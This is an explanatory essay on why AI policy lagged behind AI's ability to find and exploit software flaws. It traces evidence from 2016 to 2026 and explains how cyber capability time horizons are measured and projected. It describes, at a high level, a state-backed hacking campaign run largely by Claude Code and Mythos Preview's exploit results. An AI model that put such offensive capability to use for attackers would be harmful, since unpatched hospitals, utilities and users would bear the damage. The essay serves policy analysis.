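# Why AI policy lags behind capability jumps, and how policymakers can plan for foreseeable capabilities

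## What policy lag is and what the argument about it claims

On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, nearly all without human steering. Eight weeks later, on June 2, President Trump signed the main US response, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Whether that was quick or slow depends on when we should start counting. Some critics hold that governments could have foreseen the ability well before April and prepared for it. Others think that preparing early would have done more harm than good.

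Policy lag is the time between good public evidence that a capability is coming and the date a measure addressing it takes effect. It has three parts. Recognition lag is the time officials take to notice the problem, decision lag is the time they take to agree on a measure, and implementation lag is the time they take to put it into effect. The eight weeks from April 7 to June 2 cover only part of the policy lag. They leave out however many months or years of public evidence came before the announcement, and the time after June 2, since most of the order consists of tasks that agencies had 30 or 60 days to carry out.

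*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) measures a similar lag for robots and other AI systems with bodies. It divides the lag into the time until the effects of deployment become reliably visible, the time institutions then take to respond, and the time until help reaches the workers or regions that need it. Liu starts counting once systems are in use, whereas policy lag starts earlier, with evidence that they are on the way. But Liu's rule for when the lag ends also works well for policy lag. The lag ends with a new enforceable duty, a formal review or a funded programme; a public statement or a preliminary consultation is not enough. A voluntary scheme would be a borderline case.

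A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend implied. A foreseeable capability is an ability that public evidence at the time gave good reason to expect within a policymaker's planning period, which may be several years for a statute. One event can be both. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls Mythos a capability jump in automated attacks but also describes AI's skill at finding flaws as advancing rapidly beforehand. A trend can give good reason to expect an ability within two or three years but little indication of the month it will arrive or how large the last step will be. Much of the disagreement is about how much a government can do with such an imprecise forecast.

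### How software flaws get found and fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Large programs nearly always contain some. A serious one may let an outsider steal data, take over a machine or knock it offline. In 2021, a vulnerability in Log4j, a component used in many other programs, suddenly put millions of systems at risk. An exploit is the working code, or the series of steps, that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. Writing a sophisticated exploit used to take skilled people days or weeks.

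A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, though usage varies slightly. Anthropic uses the term for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, while IAPS uses it only for flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is out. The fix, called a patch, is a change to the code that removes the flaw.

Remediation is everything that happens after a flaw is discovered, and most of it is slow human work. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and report it privately to the software's maintainers, who then write and release a patch. The patch only protects computers where it is installed, so every hospital, bank and household that runs the software has to install it. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, the convention is for the finder to wait 90 days before publishing details of the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch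 if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update.

The wait matters because attackers also learn where the flaw is from the disclosure. Using a public tracker, IAPS put the average time from disclosure to a working exploit at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The tracker counts only flaws with a known exploit, so these averages do not describe the typical flaw, but they show how little time the owner of an unpatched system may now have. Hospitals and public utilities often cannot take equipment offline to update it, and some systems go unpatched for months or years.

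Automated vulnerability discovery, in which a machine finds software flaws with little or no human guidance, speeds up the first step of this process but does not by itself speed up the later ones. A little over six weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic reported that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. Attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders would use the tool to find and fix, so a rule that keeps it from attackers may keep it from defenders too.

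### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The complaint that control comes too late is much older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

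Controlling a technology becomes slow largely because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how a spreading technology attracts groups with an interest in its survival, who then obstruct control. The article tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience with pollution, nuclear power and aviation, and concludes that the tension is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators have done comparatively well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, emits gases that chemists already understand. Regulators have struggled more with, among other things, technological capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

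AI that finds software flaws seems to belong partly to both groups. The harm comes through unpatched flaws, which security engineers have understood for decades. But the ability arose from a general-purpose model's skill at coding and reasoning, and it is much harder to define in law than a smokestack.

As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge wanted governments to make decisions that people could easily correct once they proved wrong, rather than simply forecast harder. That meant, for instance, keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling think later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work.

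Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the problem "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 collection by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, describes a gap that is widening because technologies are developing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react.

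One of Marchant's examples involves a problem that any careful reader of the statute could have foreseen, not a surprise invention. The US Congress tied legal duties on air quality to a particular ozone standard, in the same statute that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard from time to time. Congress did not provide for the duties to change when the standard did, and enforcing them unaltered after an update would be absurd.

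Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of pre-emptive technology regulation, treats the two ideas as nearly the same. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he called the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem that puts more stress on social causes and implies a remedy, early control. But Collingridge assumes that policymakers know too little in the early stage, while the pacing problem can arise even when a legislature knows what is coming, because it can still spend three years on a bill. This difference matters for AI. Those who say that governments should have been ready for Mythos are in effect denying that Collingridge's first difficulty applied, because they believe enough was known and institutions did not use it.

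Anticipatory governance is the main scholarly answer to both problems. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the institutional capacity to manage emerging technologies while intervention can still work. In practice, officials build foresight into policymaking by scanning for early signs, studying trends, writing scenarios and checking how existing rules would perform in them. They need not predict the future with certainty. The European Union has pursued a legislative version called future-proofing, for example by regulating what a technology does and avoiding wording that ties a law to one technical design.

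It is unclear how much such drafting achieves. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds in mid-2024 and found agreement that whether AI rules stay relevant will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their technical details or scope. The panel was small and had very few members from industry, but its answers suggest that a government could foresee a capability and legislate for it, yet still lag because of poor implementation or enforcement.

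### The argument in three premises

The case that AI policy should have been ready for automated vulnerability discovery rests on three claims.

1. The capability was foreseeable.
2. Lawmakers and officials wrote AI policy without reference to it.
3. Taking it into account earlier would have led to better outcomes.

If all three are true, there is a strong reason to start planning now for the next ability that public evidence points to. Each premise needs a different kind of support. The first requires evidence that was public at the time and good by the standards of the time, judged without hindsight, so a lucky guess is not enough. The second can be checked mostly by reading legal texts, though a law may cover an ability in general terms without naming it. The third is a counterfactual claim. It requires that a useful measure was available, that it would have worked, and that its benefits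 would have justified its burdens, including the burden of preparing for other forecasts that fail.

This three-step form is a reconstruction, and people who make this argument rely on different parts of it. On foreseeability, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that technical communities had long anticipated AI's effects on security, citing a 2019 National Academies study. That claim is broader than a forecast that machines would find zero-days unaided, and specialists' expectations may take years to reach a legislature.

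Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, made a more pointed case in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, nine months before Mythos. He argued that AI was automating both the attack and the defence of software, and that whoever got there first would gain a large but temporary advantage. He doubted that anyone could predict AI's wider consequences with much confidence, but identified software security as one area where the change was already under way. He said the US defence department did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed", which is a complaint about decision lag more than recognition lag.

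In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published the same month, Chorev and Predd (2025) drew a general lesson from the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They wrote that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, emphasize the third premise and future cases. They consider Mythos fairly easy to deal with, because major software makers may have needed only a few weeks of private access to find and patch their flaws. Vaccines and protective stockpiles take far longer. They argue that a government that has prepared nothing before AI makes biological weapons easier to build would either crack down in a panic or have no useful response left. They also say that new capabilities often emerge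 unexpectedly, so their case for preparation does not depend on anyone having predicted Mythos. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) adds another problem with reacting late: without a shared understanding of risk, officials cannot tell a new danger from an old vulnerability "in a more powerful wrapper".

The opponents are just as varied. Leicht and Phillips-Robins name the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as influential voices who dismiss most such concerns as hypothetical, though Sacks conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". Another Lawfare essay accepts the pacing problem, but its author would rather keep studying than regulate too early, because legal mistakes are hard to undo and rules written for older technology end up governing newer technology. This is close to Collingridge's own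 worry about entrenchment, but applied to law instead of technology.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and rejects calls to future-proof the legal system against AI. The dangers the article identifies in technology-specific lawmaking include that lawmakers can know little about the technology, that large firms influence the rules, and that the rules stay fixed while the technology changes. It uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, as a case study in bad enforcement. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, argues that Mythos changed the political debate but not the right policy, so even a correct forecast would not have justified making developers seek permission.

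Others object to the picture of law trailing behind technology. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* criticises the "law-lag narrative", in which inventions arrive unplanned and take governments entirely by surprise. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) grants that the familiar complaint about law coming too early or too late may be accurate, but warns that it hides what law is already doing while a technology is being developed. If these critics are right, testing the second premise requires looking beyond statutes with "AI" in the title.

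People who want more done also disagree among themselves. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. On that view, an earlier start would have helped only if governments had spent the extra time on those repairs.

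## Early signs that AI would find software flaws, 2016 to April 2026

The public record on automated vulnerability discovery covers about ten years before April 7, 2026. Some of the evidence was discouraging at the time, which is easy to overlook in hindsight, and a fair test of the first premise, that the capability was foreseeable, has to include it.

### Machines that hunted for flaws before language models

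Part of the search for software flaws has long been automated. The main method is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of mostly random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing finds many flaws cheaply, but people have traditionally had to set up the tool, work out what each crash means and write the fix.

In 2013, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge to automate finding and patching software flaws. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes the final, held on August 4, 2016. For almost ten hours, seven machines had to find and patch flaws in the software they were defending while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. The software was custom-made for the event, so no machine could have known its flaws in advance. Mayhem won the $2 million prize. The day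 after the final, DARPA (2016) announced that the organisers of a hacking contest for human experts had invited Mayhem to compete. Mayhem did badly against the human experts.

An official who read the results that week could have concluded that full automation was possible in principle. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the event a "proof of principle" and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which "didn't go very far". The contest did not show when machines would be able to do the same on real software, and none of the contestants was a general-purpose AI model.

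Eighteen months later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) warned of the danger directly in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They considered only technologies that existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years. These included automated vulnerability discovery, which they expected to help defenders but also to ease attackers' shortage of skilled labour.

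They also gave a rough guide to the tasks on which AI would do well, including those with quick signals of progress and plenty of data on how people had succeeded at them. Finding memory errors, a common class of serious flaw, fits this description well. A crash shows at once that a guess was right, and programmers have published details of many thousands of past flaws. But their guide was general, and they warned against expecting rapid progress on any particular task.

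The report was right about the subject but less helpful about the method and timing. It pointed to deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and reward, as a likely source of progress. The ability came from large language models, though developers now train those partly by reinforcement learning too. The five-year period ended in February 2023, more than a year and a half before the first public case of an AI agent finding a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. On this evidence, an official in 2018 could sensibly have put the subject on a watch list and perhaps funded some research, but a binding rule would have been hard to defend.

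### Language models start to find real flaws

At the end of 2023, the evidence suggested that language models were bad at finding software flaws. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) tested eight of the most capable models then available on 228 pieces of code. The models gave inconsistent answers, backed them with faulty reasoning and did badly in realistic scenarios. One could reasonably have cited this paper to argue that the problem was years away, although the "(Yet?)" in its title left open the possibility that models would improve.

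The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that assesses threats to computer systems, was also cautious. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a two-year assessment published on January 24, 2024, it said AI was likely to make the search for vulnerabilities more efficient. But it expected the work to keep relying on human experts, so that only attackers who were already capable would gain much. It judged more advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

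The NCSC also stated that its forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in AI during the period. It advised keeping this assumption under review, because a breakthrough could have large implications for zero-day exploits. To benefit fully from the assessment, someone in government had to keep checking whether the assumption behind its mild forecast still held.

The first good reason to check came that autumn, when Google Project Zero (2024), a team that looks for software flaws unknown to the software's makers, described an AI agent called Big Sleep that it had built with Google DeepMind. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, along with the programmers' description of each change, and asked it to look for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, found an exploitable memory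 flaw. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

SQLite's own tests and years of fuzzing had missed the flaw, partly because the most widely used fuzzing set-ups either left out the affected component or contained an older version of it. But when the team ran a suitable fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, it still did not find it.

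A typical fuzzer tries inputs blindly and favours those that reach new parts of the program. It struggles when a crash needs several unlikely conditions at once, because it gets no feedback when it meets only some of them. A language model, by contrast, can read the code, the programmers' comments and the history of earlier repairs. It can spot an assumption that usually holds but may sometimes fail, and write a test to check it. In one later case, a model found a flaw in an image library whose programmers had assumed that compressing data never makes it larger. A fuzzer could have run every line of that library without breaking the assumption.

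The older tools remain useful because language models also report flaws that do not exist, and these tools can confirm that a suspected memory error is real.

The Big Sleep team called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective. So in late 2024 an official had proof that a language model could do this once, after researchers had given it a promising place to start. The result didn't show how often it would work or what it would cost, but it justified another look at the NCSC's assumption.

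### Warnings and results in 2025

The NCSC assessed the threat again in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on May 7, 2025, and this time made the search for vulnerabilities central. It now thought it highly likely that "the most significant AI cyber development" would come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. It also wrote that "technical surprise is likely".

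Its main reassurance was that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely to 2027", because skilled people would need to stay involved. On the probability scale that British government analysts use, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent. A minister who took the word in its everyday sense would have thought the risk was lower than the analysts meant.

The NCSC expected the gains in zero-day discovery to go to skilled groups that could adapt AI models or build their own for the purpose. A year later the leading example was a general-purpose model that its developer had not specifically trained to find flaws. This does not refute the NCSC's assessment, which was about attackers, but a government that watched only for specialised hacking systems would have missed the model.

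Much stronger evidence came three months after the NCSC's warning, from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA had started this competition, its second, in 2023. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the event, calls it the largest yet for fully autonomous systems of this kind. This time the systems could use language models, and they worked on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code. The comparison below shows the results of the final and of the semifinal a year earlier.

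| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so older accounts have lower percentages. The systems also produced patches for 11 of the 18 real flaws. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

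DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports an average cost of about $152 per successful task, such as proving that a flaw exists or fixing it, and says the teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and model use. These costs exclude the two years of expert labour spent building the systems. The totals also pool seven systems, so they overstate what any one of them did, and success on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that programmers introduce by accident.

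Even with these caveats, the August 2025 results changed what an official could reasonably believe. The systems had more than doubled their success rates in a year, on real software, and cost far less than human labour. Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA office responsible, said that the competition had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible", according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). Fisher was talking mainly about fixing flaws, and DARPA presented the result as good news for defenders. But four of the seven teams released their systems to the public the day DARPA announced the winners, and the rest were to follow, so attackers could study them too.

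Big Sleep also kept finding flaws in widely used software. Google Cloud reported that in one 2025 case, the agent and Google's threat analysts found an SQLite flaw known only to attackers, and Google got it fixed before the attackers could use it. This was a better result for defence than the previous year's, though the analysts' intelligence had helped narrow the search.

The clearest sign of misuse came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details or presenting public information as secret.

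The attackers relied mostly on existing hacking tools, so the campaign was better evidence of automated hacking in general than of a new ability to find unknown flaws. It technically fit the NCSC's forecast, published only about half a year earlier, because people were still involved. But they did much less than an ordinary reader of the forecast would have expected. Officials could now stop treating hostile states' use of AI agents as hypothetical.

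### From 500 flaws to thousands

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, on Anthropic's security research team, had put the model on an isolated computer with standard programming and testing tools but no special instructions on how to find vulnerabilities. It found serious flaws even in projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of hours of processor time, and some of those flaws were decades old.

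False reports burden the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, so the team concentrated on memory errors, which are comparatively easy to confirm, and researchers validated each flaw before reporting it. The count of 500 is therefore fairly reliable, but the result is weaker evidence of AI's ability to find other kinds of flaw, such as logic errors that never cause a crash.

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) covered this the same day, so officials could learn of it without reading a technical blog. Some programmers assumed it was advertising. Willison (2026), a software blog, quoted a reply from a former vulnerability researcher, who thought that finding flaws might suit language models better than any other software task and advised the doubters, "do not bet against LLMs on this". A month later, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported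 in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025.

By this point, AI was already finding software vulnerabilities. It was still unclear how well a model could turn those flaws into exploits, but the public evidence was reassuring. Anthropic wrote in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

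The reassurance lasted about a month, until April 7, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical details behind the Mythos Preview announcement. The thousands of flaws included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had remained for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video program that fuzzers and human reviewers have examined heavily.

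The change in exploitation was larger. Opus 4.6 had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's normal protections, so this does not mean Mythos Preview found 181 ways to break into a real user's computer, but the difference between the two models is still large. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws overnight, and had complete, working exploits the next morning.

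Outsiders could verify little of this on the day. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. Anthropic had also partly extrapolated its count of serious flaws. Outside experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them, and Anthropic assumed that they would agree about as often on the others. It published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld reports so that people could later check that it had them in April.

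Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite eighteen months before Carlini and colleagues wrote that "the trajectory is clear". Their description of models that had been unable to find any nontrivial flaw only several months earlier makes the change look more sudden than it was.

### Small models and the Mythos flaws

Some critics denied that Mythos Preview was much of an advance. Their best evidence came from Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it builds its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments), recognised the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating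 system.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models worked out the full chain of reasoning behind it. Another correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but labeled the OpenBSD code secure.

A reader then suggested showing the models the fixed FreeBSD code as a control. Fort ran this test three times on each of six models. Only one model correctly cleared the fixed code every time, while three reported a flaw every time. So the perfect score on the original test partly reflects a tendency to report flaws in any code that a researcher presents as suspicious.

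The experiment shows that cheap models could do much of the analysis once someone had narrowed the search. But picking the right few dozen lines out of millions is a large part of the work, and Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show the models could have found the flaws on their own in a large program or turned them into working attacks.

In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to close that gap. Fort wrote a simple program that sent every file in the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 of them, to one of OpenAI's smallest models, then had the model review its own findings. The scan took ten hours, and the whole set of experiments cost less than $100. Hundreds of candidate flaws remained after this review, and Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with the help of other AI tools. Some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating another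 that was about 26 years old.

This is better evidence, because nobody told the model where to look. It also suggests that a well-designed system around a weak model can filter out many false alarms. In a separate test on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, five of the six models raised no false alarm about the flaw once it was fixed. But Fort does not say what share of the top candidates were real, and expects the method would have missed many of the flaws AISLE had found with its fuller system. The scan also did not produce anything like Mythos Preview's exploits.

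These results make the first premise easier to defend, although critics used them to play Mythos down. DeepSeek R1, one of the models that spotted the FreeBSD flaw, had been available to download since January 2025. AISLE had been finding flaws in important open-source software since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. If discovery was already this widespread before April 2026, governments had more chance to notice it.

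### How much of this was foreseeable

By August 2025, public evidence gave good reason to expect that AI would soon find many serious flaws in real software with little human help. The rough timing was also foreseeable, since an NCSC assessment had pointed to the years up to 2027. Mythos Preview arrived eleven months after that assessment.

The size of the jump was much harder to predict, mostly because of exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. An official relying on Anthropic's own published comparison in March would have expected defenders to keep an advantage longer than they did.

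It is less clear that discovery jumped. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded many more serious vulnerabilities in April and May 2026 than in 2025, with the May figure 262 percent above the earlier baseline. But companies were also spending much more on searching for them, partly through Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute took a middle view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calling the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

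No one could have predicted from the public record which month AI would reach this capability or which developer would get there first. Nor could anyone have been sure that the first developer would restrict access to its model, as it did, which gave defenders some time. A government that planned on such a delay would have been relying on luck.

The length of the policy lag depends on the starting date. The 2018 warning was general and Big Sleep was one experimental result, so the NCSC's assessment of May 2025 and DARPA's final that August are easier to defend as starting points. The US executive order of June 2, 2026 came almost thirteen months after the assessment and almost ten months after the final, and most of its tasks were still to be done. Failure to notice cannot explain all of that delay, because a senior DARPA official had publicly described the change in August 2025. But DARPA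 funds research and does not write rules for AI developers, and the people who do may have heard about the change later.

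## Measuring cyber capability and projecting it forward

Counts of discovered flaws are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, because they also depend on how much people spend looking for flaws. To compare models from different years, researchers need a fixed set of tasks and a common scale. The most widely used scale is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR introduced for software work in March 2025. A model's cyber time horizon applies the same method to security, measuring how long a task, in the time it takes human experts, the model can complete at a stated success rate.

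### How researchers measure a time horizon

1. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths, from minutes to many hours. In a typical security task, the model has to break into a small test system or work out what a program does without seeing its source code.
2. They time human experts on the tasks. Where they can't do that, they ask experts to estimate the time.
3. They run a model several times on every task and record how often it succeeds.
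4. They fit a curve to success rate against task length. Models usually do better on tasks that are short for people, so the curve falls as tasks get longer.
5. They read off the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent or 80 percent.

The usual curve is p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β), where p is the chance of success, L is the time an expert needs, and β sets how steeply success falls. H is the 50 percent horizon, meaning the value of L at which p is one half. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter than H, and is a quarter of H if β is 1. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

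*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, points out that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person five hours in minutes, and it will fail some tasks that a person can do quickly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at security tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This result applies only to tasks similar to the ones AISI used, in AISI's own set-up, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

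### From a doubling time to a date

If horizons grow exponentially, the horizon t months from now is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months. Turned around, the wait for a target horizon H is t = d × log2(H/H0).

Suppose today's horizon is one hour and an official wants to know when models will handle a 40-hour task, about a week of expert work. The horizon would have to double 5.3 times. That would take about 43 months with a doubling time of 8 months, or about 25 months with a doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI has published both doubling times, so revising this one parameter moves the date by about 18 months. The table extends the example to the other landmarks that *The Customer Is the Builder* uses.

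| Target horizon | Wait if d = 8 months | Wait if d = 4.7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 40 hours (a week) | 43 months | 25 months | 18 months |
| 167 hours (a month) | 59 months | 35 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 88 months | 52 months | 36 months |

A modest error in the starting point matters less than an error in d. If today's true horizon were two hours, every projected date would move earlier by one doubling time. An error in d repeats with every doubling, so it grows with the distance to the target. A statute that took three years to pass and put into effect would be in force about half a year before the 40-hour mark on the slower estimate, but almost a year after it on the faster one.

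### How fast cyber horizons have grown

The 8-month figure comes from November 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the security tasks that models could complete half the time were under ten minutes long in early 2023 and over an hour long by mid-2025. AISI called eight months "an estimated upper bound", so growth could have been faster, and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

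In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80 percent horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering appeared. It published this internal estimate only after testing two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were well above even this faster trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a new one. It also warned that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

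In March 2026, an official relying on AISI's published work would therefore have used the slower estimate, although a faster one was already public. Peters (2025), an independent researcher, had applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks in June 2025 and found a doubling time of roughly 5 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts to measure how long the tasks take humans.

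| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Security | Models up to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Security | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Security | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
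| METR, as AISI calculates it | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |

Estimates based on data that starts later mostly give shorter doubling times. Either progress sped up around 2024 or growth was never quite exponential, and in both cases a trend line fitted to the whole history will predict capabilities later than they arrive. But starting later leaves fewer models to fit. AISI tested how much its pre-Mythos estimate depended on any single model by leaving out each one in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

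The groups agree much less about how long the horizon is. Peters put the best models' 50 percent horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025, while AISI put it at over an hour at about the same time. They used different tasks, and Peters ran the models in a single shot, which probably lowered their scores. A tenfold gap is more than three doublings, or about 16 months of progress at Peters's rate. The doubling times are decent evidence that capability was growing fast, but a model's cyber horizon on a given date means little apart from the test used to measure it.

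### Models that outgrew the tests

AISI could tell that Mythos Preview had beaten the trend but not by how much, because the model solved all of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. To produce any estimate, AISI had to keep the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without it, models succeed so often that their success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer, which leaves no curve to fit.

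METR had already run into the same problem with software tasks. It estimated a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". At the rate METR measured for models since 2023, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 16 months.

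In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. It still judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of private information from Anthropic, which had begun to substitute for public testing. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added in its headline that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

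One response is to test models on whole attacks instead of short tasks. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. The best known, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

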